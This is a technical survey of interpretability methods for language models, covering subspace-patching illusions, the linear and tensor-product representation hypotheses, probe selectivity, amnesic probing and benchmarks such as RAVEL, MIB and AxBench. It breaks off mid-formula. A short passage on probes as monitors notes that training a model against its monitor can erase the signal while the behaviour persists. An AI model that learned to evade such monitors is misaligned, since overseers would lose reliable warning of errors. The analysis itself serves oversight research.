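*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes a separate problem with linear maps, which it calls an interpretability illusion. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $u$ and $v$, and the model computes its answer somewhere else. The first entry, $u$, is 1 when the model is about to answer "Paris" and $-1$ when it is about to answer "Rome", but no later part of the network reads it. The second entry, $v$, is 0 in every ordinary run, but setting it to 1 would raise the score for "Paris" relative to "Rome" by 1.

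Copying the whole state from a Paris run into a Rome run changes $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and has no effect. Copying only along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ changes $(-1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and raises the score by 1. This swap adds half the difference in $u$, which the model ignores, to $v$, which the model doesn't normally use. A researcher could conclude that the direction carries the answer, although this state plays no part in producing it. Adding more directions to the swap doesn't necessarily help, because the effect stays the same if those directions hardly vary in the data.

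In a reply, Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that such cases involve dormant pathways. A direction can include something the model ignores and still be correct. In the adding network, the output is $n_1$, so the model ignores $n_2$, yet the correct direction for $S$ gives both neurons equal weight. The difference is that $n_1$ changes with $S$ in ordinary runs, whereas $v$ never changes.

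Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general account that doesn't depend on finding a dormant pathway. Let $\Delta=h_s-h_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and $w$ the gradient of the output score with respect to the state. To first order, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the score by

$$e(d)=(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

Summing this over a full set of orthogonal directions gives $w\cdot\Delta$, the first-order effect of swapping the whole state. So swapping along one direction can move the score more than swapping the whole state only if the remaining directions move it back. In the Paris example, swapping along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of 1, swapping along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ has an effect of $-1$, and swapping the whole state has an effect of 0.

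Tanyel and Ayvaz show that researchers can calculate the largest first-order effect of any single direction before training, as the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of $\mathbb E[w\Delta^\top]$, where $w$ is the gradient and $\Delta$ is the change in state. For a single pair of inputs, the best direction bisects the angle $\theta$ between $w$ and $\Delta$. If the whole state has a positive effect, the best direction's effect is $\frac12(1+1/\cos\theta)$ times as large, or 1.5 times at 60 degrees. The two effects are equal only if $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way, and work on probing and steering directions suggests that they rarely do.

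Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the source answer becomes more likely, so training DAS with it should push the learned direction towards this maximum. The experimental results are consistent with this. On a movie-review task with Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping a single direction in the last state before the output had 3.0 times the effect of swapping the whole state. This ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with a squared error aimed at the whole-state effect, the learned direction's effect came close to that target across fourteen models. They changed nothing else about the method, so most of the excess came from the objective.

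The same excess appears in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of swapping the whole state. Arora and colleagues had taken the high scores as evidence that DAS finds the features with the strongest causal effects. IIA can hide the problem because it only measures how often the source answer ranks first. If swapping the whole state already puts that answer first, a direction with three times the effect scores no higher.

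Earlier in the network, the whole-state effect is a less reliable reference because the output also depends on other positions. Swapping one position may have no effect if another carries the same information, as with the redundant heads in the previous section. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also swapped each position together with one other region of the same layer and used the larger of the two effects. DAS still had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at most places. At some, DAS had an effect even though swapping the whole state had no significant effect, mostly because the learned direction changed how much later layers attended to that position.

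Other researchers reached related conclusions in 2026. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Grant and colleagues showed that interventions can push hidden states outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. Bao and colleagues trained the swap to match the model's full output distribution on the source input, rather than to maximize the probability of one answer.

These remedies suit tasks where the right output after the swap is the answer to the source input. They don't carry over directly to a variable like $S$. In the adding network, a correct swap of $S$ gives 12, but swapping the whole layer gives 15. Swapping $n_1$ alone also gives 15, so it matches the whole-state effect even though $n_1$ is neither $S$ nor $z$. To test whether the layer contains $S$, a researcher still has to compare the output with the algorithm's prediction on inputs where rival algorithms predict different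 outputs.

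## One structure of representations behind several methods

In causal abstraction, researchers start from an algorithm and look for its variables in a network. They can also start from the hidden states and ask how the model composes them. If all hidden states follow the same rule, methods that look unrelated may work because each relies on some consequence of that rule. Under the best-known proposal, the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction, and a hidden state is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. The tensor product hypothesis adds a rule for combining a concept with its place in a structure, such as the subject of a sentence.

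### What "linear" means

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three meanings of "linear representation". Word pairs that differ in one concept may differ in the same direction, so that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". A linear probe may be able to measure the concept, or adding a vector to the representation may change it.

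They connect the three at the model's output, where a token's score is the inner product of the final hidden state and the token's unembedding vector $\gamma$. Suppose the vocabulary has four words, with unembedding vectors $(0,0)$ for "king", $(1,0)$ for "queen", $(0.6,0.8)$ for the French "roi" and $(1.6,0.8)$ for "reine". The direction from English to French is $(0.6,0.8)$. Its inner product with the hidden state is the log-odds of "roi" over "king", so the direction works as a probe for the language of the next word. But adding it to the hidden state also raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.6. A good steering vector for language should not affect gender, because language and gender can vary independently.

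Park and colleagues find that vector by changing the inner product. Their causal inner product puts the directions of any two freely varying concepts at right angles. One version is

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma',$$

where the covariance is taken over the whole vocabulary. The steering vector is then the probing direction multiplied by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$. For the four words this gives a multiple of $(0,1.25)$, the clean edit from the earlier example of reading and writing directions. The same word pairs therefore supply both a probe and a steering vector, and Park and colleagues report experiments on LLaMA-2 that support the connection.

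This differs from Haufe and colleagues' correction, which multiplies a probe's direction by the covariance of the hidden states. The two rules agree for every concept only if one rule's matrix is a multiple of the other's. Park and colleagues' derivation applies to the final layer, but most steering takes place in the middle of a network. Sadeghi and Becker found different optimal directions for the two tasks in middle layers, which fits the general idea but doesn't test this inner product.

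Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. A steering vector passes through the map from model A to model B, but a probe needs the transpose of the map from B to A because it must score B's states. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Transferred mean differences kept a smaller share of their steering effect than probes did of their performance in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine pairs were inconclusive by the preset criteria. If models share a structure, it may be more useful for transferring probes than for transferring steering vectors.

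Orthogonality is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions for gender, translation and a country's capital are orthogonal where the theory predicts. But two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal, typically with a cosine of about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of Park and colleagues' paper and its sequel on categorical and hierarchical concepts, argues that the orthogonality reported for such concepts occurs practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't.

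How much the hypothesis unifies also depends on which version is meant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, on which some features are approximately linear, from a strong one, on which all or nearly all are. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe can separate the values of a concept even if no consistent direction leads from one value to another. Suppose a red circle is at $(0,0)$, a blue circle at $(1,0)$, a red square at $(0,1)$ and a blue square at $(1,2)$. The first coordinate separates the colours perfectly, but the step from red to blue is $(1,0)$ for circles and $(1,1)$ for squares. A probe's success is therefore evidence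 for a weaker claim than the one steering needs.

### Whether the architecture forces linearity

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that transformers have to represent many features linearly. Attention heads move information between positions through a linear map, and the unembedding matrix is also a linear map. Saurez, Lee and Har call a feature communicable if it occurs in more than one context and its value is a linear function of the output of such a map. Their theorem is that the relevant part of the hidden state lies in the same subspace in every context.

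The definition already contains most of this conclusion. If $\phi^\top W_Uh$ gives the feature's value in every context (with $h$ as a column vector and $W_U$ oriented to match), then so does the dot product of $h$ with the direction $W_U^\top\phi$. The theorem doesn't show that the features a model uses are communicable. For example, a feed-forward module could use whether two entries of the hidden state have the same sign, which can't be read from any single direction. Saurez and colleagues concede that features involved in nonlinear gating, such as the choice of which positions an attention head attends to, may not follow the rule.

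Their experiment is more informative. They trained small transformers to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear classifier in place of the unembedding matrix. The classifier reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded. So a nonlinear readout allows linear structure but doesn't require it. The middle layers of an ordinary transformer also feed into nonlinear modules, so they are presumably also less constrained to represent information linearly.

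*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes linearity to the training objective and the bias of gradient descent. Its theory assumes that the model scores tokens by inner products, so the experiment with a nonlinear classifier doesn't contradict it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes another theorem, which states that under certain conditions, if a linear property holds in one model, it holds in every model that assigns the same probabilities to text.

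Saurez and colleagues also infer that the hidden state for the word "France" gives the direction for France. They used such directions to classify phrases like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" without labels. Using the best attention head in LLaMA3-8B, they classified 83% of the phrases correctly for five countries and 84% for six kinds of animal. Guessing would give 20% and 17%, though picking the best of about a thousand heads inflates the scores.

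### Encoding a sequence

A plain sum of concept vectors can't represent order. If the state for the sequence 2, 1, 7 is the sum of a vector for each number, the sequence 2, 7, 1 has the same state. One could give "7 in third place" its own vector, separate from "7 in second place". Zhang and McCoy (2026) object in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that this takes very many vectors and doesn't explain how the two vectors are related.

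They propose that hidden states are tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s. The content of a structure consists of fillers (here the numbers), and each filler occupies a role (here a position). Every filler has a vector $f$, every role has a vector $r$, and the code for the whole structure is the sum of their outer products:

$$E=\sum_i f_i r_i^\top.$$

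Let the fillers be $f_2=(1,0)$, $f_1=(0,1)$ and $f_7=(-1,0)$, and let the roles be $r_{1st}=(1,0,0)$, $r_{2nd}=(1,1,0)$ and $r_{3rd}=(0,0,1)$. Then 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 have different codes:

$$E_{217}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\1&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad E_{271}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

We can recover the first number by multiplying $E_{217}$ by an unbinding vector $u$, whose inner product is 1 with the first role vector and 0 with the others. Here $u=(1,-1,0)$, and $E_{217}u=(1,0)$, the vector for 2. Such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

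A network's hidden states have their own coordinates, so Zhang and McCoy flatten the matrix $E$ and apply a linear map, $h=W\,\mathrm{vec}(E)+b$. They fit the fillers, roles, $W$ and $b$ to the network's hidden states by minimising the squared error, and call the result a tensor product encoder (TPE).

### Four methods from one formula

Changing the second number from 1 to 5 changes the state by $W\,\mathrm{vec}((f_5-f_1)r_{2nd}^\top)$, whatever the other numbers are. Additive analogies therefore hold. For example, the state for (2, 1, 7) minus the state for (3, 1, 0) plus the state for (3, 5, 0) equals the state for (2, 5, 7).

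A linear probe is unbinding followed by a comparison. The probe for role $j$ has the weights

$$W_{probe}=F(u_j^\top\otimes I)W^+,$$

where $W^+$ is a pseudoinverse that approximately undoes $W$, the middle term unbinds the role, and the rows of $F$ are the filler vectors. In the example, unbinding the first role gives $(1,0)$, whose inner products with the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 are 1, 0 and $-1$, so the probe answers 2.

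Zhang and McCoy construct an SAE with one dictionary feature for each filler-role pair, such as "linguist as subject". The encoder computes $f^\top Eu_j$ from the hidden state and then applies a ReLU. The decoder is the encoder's pseudoinverse.

Activation patching uses the same difference as the analogy. If two prompts differ only in whether the subject is a linguist or an actor, their states should differ by $W\,\mathrm{vec}((f_{linguist}-f_{actor})r_{subj}^\top)$. A researcher could then compute one prompt's state from the other's without running the model on both.

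These derivations require only that each filler-role pair adds a fixed vector to the state and that those vectors are distinct enough for the mapping to be inverted. The vectors need not be outer products. The linear representation hypothesis already allows this if every pair counts as a concept. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this alternative to outer products in a footnote to *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, but find it unlikely because a model would have to learn a separate vector for every combination of word and position.

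The TPEs in Zhang and McCoy's experiments are also flexible enough to express this alternative. The TPEs had 64 dimensions for fillers and 64 for roles on sequences with 20 numbers, a few special tokens and nine roles. On sentences with 82 different words in three roles, they had at least 128 dimensions for fillers and four for roles. With that many dimensions, the outer products can all be linearly independent, in which case $W$ can map each filler-role pair to any vector. A good fit therefore shows that the pairs contribute additively, but not that their vectors share a structure.

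### The experiments

Zhang and McCoy first trained six small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the encoder's final state with the TPE's approximation, the decoder still produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time on average. The approximations captured an average of 94% of the variance in the states ($R^2 = 0.94$). This is good evidence for additivity in these networks, because a sum of separate contributions could not have approximated the states this well if the vector for a number had depended heavily on its neighbours.

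The evidence from larger models is more mixed. Every sentence had the form "the linguist will see the student.", with 77 occupations and five verbs. $R^2$ was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models and 0.64 to 0.74 for three language models, measured at the final full stop. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the language models scored lower because training doesn't optimise the state at the full stop to represent a sentence. But only three words vary, and they determine the state completely, so the missing quarter to third of the variance must come from interactions between the words, unless the fit was imperfect. The experiments also don't show that the models divide up less regular sentences in this way, because Zhang and McCoy specified the roles by hand.

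The methods built from the TPEs mostly performed like their trained counterparts. Feature quality in the table is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with its word and role than on a sentence without them, so 50% is chance. The SAE rows are averages over six models.

| Test | Trained | Built from a TPE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the subject, EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% | 100% |
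| Probe for the subject, ModernBERT | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| Probe for the subject, Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Probe for the fifth number, LSTM that copies | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| Probe for the first number, GRU that reverses | 58.7% | 57.3% |
| Supervised SAE, $R^2$ | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Supervised SAE, feature quality | 99.3% | 98.9% |

The probe results add little to what the fit already shows. A TPE learns from labelled examples to predict hidden states from words, and inverting it gives a linear map from hidden states back to words. Wherever the contributions are additive and distinct, that map should resemble a trained probe, whether or not a tensor product is involved. For the recurrent networks, the inversion has to recover 4,096 numbers from as few as 256, and Zhang and McCoy say they have no principled explanation for why it works.

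The SAE reconstructions are even weaker evidence. For Qwen3-8B, the constructed SAE had an $R^2$ of 0.99, while the TPE it was built from had 0.71 on the same kind of state. This is probably because the SAE receives the real state and passes on a continuous value for each of its 159 features, so it can preserve variation that the TPE fails to predict. On sentences that vary in only three words, 159 well-spread directions might reconstruct the states well regardless of what the directions mean. A comparison with arbitrary directions would have tested this.

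In the patching experiment, the model read a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student" and completed its passive version, "the student will be seen by the". Zhang and McCoy compared ordinary patching with the constructed version at every layer and at 14 token positions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998 on OLMo-2-13B, and slightly higher on the other two language models. This is surprisingly high for an approximation that misses about a third of the variance in OLMo's final layer. But each state they inserted in the constructed version was a real state minus a difference predicted by the TPE, so the real state supplied everything the TPE couldn't explain.

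The effect of a wrong predicted difference would depend on which run received the constructed state, and the paper's description fits either run. Suppose the predicted difference were zero. If the state went back into its own run, it would have no effect, and the scores would disagree with ordinary patching. If it went into the other run, the procedure would be ordinary patching, and the correlation would be 1. Part of the test is easy in both versions. At the first noun, the model has read only a phrase such as "the linguist", so each layer has only 77 possible states, and a list of 77 vectors would predict every difference exactly.

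Subtracting the difference for an unrelated pair of nouns would have been a useful control. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) uses a similar control on image encoders. Subtracting the vectors for the concepts in a scene lowered a probe's accuracy on those concepts to between 0.20 and 0.32, but accuracy stayed between 0.76 and 0.83 when the researchers shuffled which vectors they subtracted.

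### Tests of shared structure

The best test of the tensor product is to have a TPE predict pairs that were not in its training data. If every pair had an unrelated vector, a TPE could not learn the vector for a missing pair, such as 13 in third place, from the other pairs. Zhang and McCoy left out one number at each position and tested sequences that contained at least one missing pair. The decoders still got 94% right on average, ranging from 82% for a GRU that copies to 100% for both simple recurrent networks. In the embedding models, $R^2$ fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on sentences with an occupation in a new role.

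McCoy and colleagues didn't run this test on language models, but they report similar generalisation there. For example, it extended to sentences with "scientist" as the subject, even though the word never had that role in training. They found good tensor product approximations in seven language models and also edited the models' states. After they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read about a clever lawyer.

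Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) provide stricter controls in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Using 192 directions, linear probes can read from its hidden states whether each of the 64 squares is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. They trained a probe with squares as roles and the squares' three possible states as fillers. With 64 dimensions for the squares, this probe was just the linear probes rewritten in another form. With 52 dimensions, that was no longer possible, but the probe still reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the linear probes' parameters. A general low-rank compression of the same size reached only 85%.

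High accuracy alone was weak evidence of shared structure. In one control, Lee and colleagues replaced OthelloGPT's states with sums of random vectors, one for each square and its contents. These states had no shared structure by design, but a tensor product probe again reached 99% accuracy. The geometry of the square vectors was stronger evidence. Distances between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar OthelloGPT's square vectors were, against 24% for the random states and 3% for a probe trained on boards with random contents. They claim only that OthelloGPT's linear directions have a common factorisation, not that the model itself uses tensor products.

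### Features with more than one dimension

Under the strong linear hypothesis, each feature has a single direction, but many features seem to need more than one. Lee and colleagues cite work that found days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers in a helix, and dates and years along curved surfaces. In a small transformer trained on multiplication, the ten digits form a pentagonal prism that separates even digits from odd ones and groups digits by their remainder after division by 5.

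A linear probe can miss such a structure even when it classifies perfectly. If the seven days are equally spaced on a circle, a probe can score each day by the inner product of the state with that day's point, and the correct day always scores highest. But the direction from Monday to Tuesday is 51 degrees away from the direction from Tuesday to Wednesday, so no single direction represents "one day later". The circle also needs only two dimensions, whereas Saurez and colleagues' general bound for seven values is six.

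Some of the higher-dimensional shapes reported in representations are hard to distinguish from chance. Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the linear hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. They represent a category as a polytope, a shape whose corners are the category's members, and test the theory on more than 900 concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that these polytopes appear nearly everywhere. Four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which almost never happens in thousands of dimensions.

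The tensor product hypothesis is compatible with a circle, because a filler's vector can have any number of dimensions, but it doesn't predict a circle rather than some other arrangement. It does predict that the arrangement will carry over between roles. If a model reads that someone moved a meeting from Monday to Thursday, its representations of the old day and the new day should use the same seven filler vectors, perhaps stretched or rotated differently for each role.

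Zhang and McCoy also claim that their hypothesis covers a nonlinear code that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found in recurrent networks. This code marks a token's position by the size of a vector instead of its direction. Decimal notation works in a similar way. If the numbers are the fillers and 1, 0.1 and 0.01 are the roles, the sequence 2, 1, 7 becomes $2+0.1+0.07=2.17$. This is a sum of products of fillers and roles, and a nonlinear decoder can read off each digit. But the roles are no longer linearly independent, so unbinding fails, and so does the derivation of linear probes, which depends on it. A code of this kind could explain why the GRU that reverses sequences performs just as well when a TPE's approximation replaces its state, even though both trained and constructed probes recover the first number less than 60% of the time.

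## Whether information that can be read out is information the model uses

A model can use information that linear probes recover poorly, such as the first number of the sequence in the GRU that reverses sequences. A probe can also read a property perfectly from a model that doesn't use it. Patchscopes and the lenses treat a successful reading as a result in itself. Causal abstraction and the framework of Bhalla and colleagues also require an intervention to have the expected effect.

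### What a probe's accuracy shows

A researcher has to make two inferences to conclude from a probe's accuracy that a model uses a property. The first is that the hidden states represent the property and the probe did not just learn the task itself. The second is that later layers depend on that representation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined the first inference. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. They also trained each kind of probe on a control task with the same 45 labels, in which each word has one randomly drawn label everywhere it appears. For example, "run" might always be labelled an adjective. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. If each occurrence had its own random label instead, no probe could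 beat chance on new text. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on the control task's meaningless labels. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points.

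*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity to show that a representation genuinely encodes the property. But in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, though other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper explains that hidden states can help a probe learn even random labels, because a state that makes its word easy to identify also makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn. Selectivity therefore depends on the model as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids control tasks by measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the hidden states, which penalises a probe for memorising.

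A control task also has to allow the same shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching with a state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One of the control tasks shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The paper measures AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The real probes beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

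### Removing the information

Selectivity does not measure whether later layers depend on the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing properties from the last hidden states of BERT, a model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

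The table gives percentages, except in the second column. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, because its input included them in this version of the test.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
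| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need. Probes for them were about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result also depends on the task. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

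They also report almost no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage from removing it. This is weak evidence, since they tested only six properties and the damage follows the same order as the number of deleted directions. BERT's states have 768 entries, so deleting any 738 directions leaves only 30. Removing dependencies lowered performance by only 5 points more than removing random directions did, while removing fine parts of speech lowered it by 44 points more. When the words were hidden from BERT, removing dependencies did the same damage as removing random directions, so that result gives no evidence that the model used them.

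### When reading is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses what a probe reads. A falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. A developer who wants an alarm when a model is about to answer wrongly needs only a signal that predicts wrong answers. The probes for correctness described earlier could provide that signal, even though no steering direction derived from them reliably improved the answers.

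The argument holds only as long as the correlation does. A probe might detect a topic on which the model often makes mistakes, then fail on other topics. Training a model against its monitor is also risky, because if the signal plays no part in producing the behaviour, training could remove the signal and leave the behaviour unchanged. Someone who relies on a monitor in these cases has a practical reason to care whether the model uses the information the monitor detects.

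Reading out information can also show when it becomes available, as when Patchscopes descriptions of "Diana, Princess of Wales" change from describing a country to describing a person over six layers. But comparisons between layers depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), while selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer because it makes the word easier to recognise.

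The layer where information is easiest to read may also differ from the layer where the model is most sensitive to changes to that information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) fine-tuned Pythia-160M to track how deeply brackets are nested. Probe accuracy was highest in the last layer, at 98.8%, but deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points on average. The drop varied considerably between training runs.

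### Comparing methods on the same job

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether methods can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. Suppose a method picks out a candidate feature for a city's continent. The researcher runs Llama 2 7B on "Paris is in the continent of" and gives that feature the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of replacements that change the target attribute correctly, and the Iso score is the share that leave other attributes alone. The final score is their average.

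A feature with no effect would get 0 for Cause and 1 for Iso, while swapping all the model's information about the city would get 1 and 0. Both average 0.5, so a method has to score higher than that to show that it has separated one attribute from the others. The dataset has five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities, and holds out either entities or prompts for testing. Huang and colleagues compared principal components, an SAE, an adversarial linear probe, learned masks over neurons and distributed alignment search (DAS). A version of DAS trained to meet both criteria at once scored highest. Its training gave it an advantage over the SAE and the principal components, which learned their features without interventions and relied on a classifier to choose the ones that best predicted each attribute.

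*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests how well methods find the circuit responsible for a task and the part of a hidden state that holds a particular variable. The tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 gets 92% on the Mary and John sentences but at most 10% on the other tasks, so there is little point in searching it for circuits for those. A fifth model was trained to contain a known circuit, so the researchers can check directly whether a method finds it.

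For circuits, they replace everything outside the circuit with values from another input and calculate

$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model})-m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ compares the model's scores for the two inputs' answers. If the whole model has $m=4$, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 5, then $f=1.25$. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and report two summaries. One rewards high values of $f$ and suits a search for components that help. The other penalises any distance from 1, so it would count 1.25 as an error, and suits someone who wants to explain everything the model does.

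Attribution methods and methods that learn a mask over components did best at finding circuits. DAS did best at finding variables, while SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. Makelov and colleagues observed two faults in SAEs that may contribute to such results. An SAE may miss a relevant attribute when another is slightly larger in the same states, or split a binary concept into many features that are harder to interpret.

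*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports later submissions to MIB. Combining several methods helped find circuits, and nonlinear maps substantially improved results in finding variables. The improvement from nonlinear maps is hard to interpret because Sutter and colleagues proved that powerful maps can make any algorithm seem to fit. MIB offers some protection against memorisation, because the private test sentences for its Mary and John task use names that don't appear in the public data.

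The third benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), covers both reading and control. It used 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features, for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. For detection, methods that needed training had 144 labelled passages per concept. The test passages included difficult negatives, such as ones that use a related word in a different sense. For steering, GPT-4o mini gave the text separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

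| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training passages | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuned edits to hidden states | – | 0.741 |
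| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |

The first three methods are statistically tied at detection. Prompting is best at steering, and ReFT-r1 is the best of the methods that steer along a single direction. Plain probes beat SAEs at detection even when the SAE feature was chosen with the same labelled passages. At steering, both versions of the SAE beat the probe. (Two gradient-based attribution methods scored below 0.5 on detection, so their scores tended to be higher for passages without the concept.)

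A detector based only on word counts, without using the model, scored within 0.03 of the best detector. Like Li and colleagues' text-only baseline, this result suggests that much of the task doesn't require hidden states. Wu and colleagues note that statistical biases in the machine-written passages help the word-count detector, so the gap might be larger on natural text.

Wu and colleagues also say they chose the steering strength separately for each method and concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen state that Wu and colleagues chose it once for all features. Better labels and simpler topics are therefore more likely than individually chosen strengths to explain Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores.

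### Why detection and steering rank methods differently

Suppose a model stores a value $y$ twice, so that each hidden state is $(y,y)$, but later layers read only the second entry. A probe that reads the first entry detects $y$ perfectly, but adding to that entry has no effect on the output. The difference between the average states for high and low $y$ points along $(1,1)$. This direction also detects $y$ perfectly, and adding it can steer the model because it changes the second entry.

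This may partly explain why the probe and the difference between averages tie at detection in AxBench but differ at steering. It also fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best steering directions lie closer to that difference. SAEs have a similar advantage over probes, because they detect with the encoder and steer with the decoder. Using labelled passages to choose an SAE feature raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Larger steering edits also made the models worse at following instructions, a drawback that detection doesn't have.

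Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied this problem for SAEs. Researchers often look for features whose activations correlate with a behaviour, then ablate them or steer with them. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first by a standard importance score barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large.

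Correlations aren't enough to establish which feature a model uses. For example, if two copies of $y$ are always equal, correlations are the same whether the model reads the first or the second. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an intervention moves states in a direction that the observed states don't cover, no statistic computed from those states and their outputs determines the size or even the sign of its effect without further assumptions about the model. Each of their test groups had at most eleven prompts, so the states in a group varied in at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions.

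A gradient provides the missing information. For an edit $\Delta(h)$ and an output $F(h)$, the average first-order effect is

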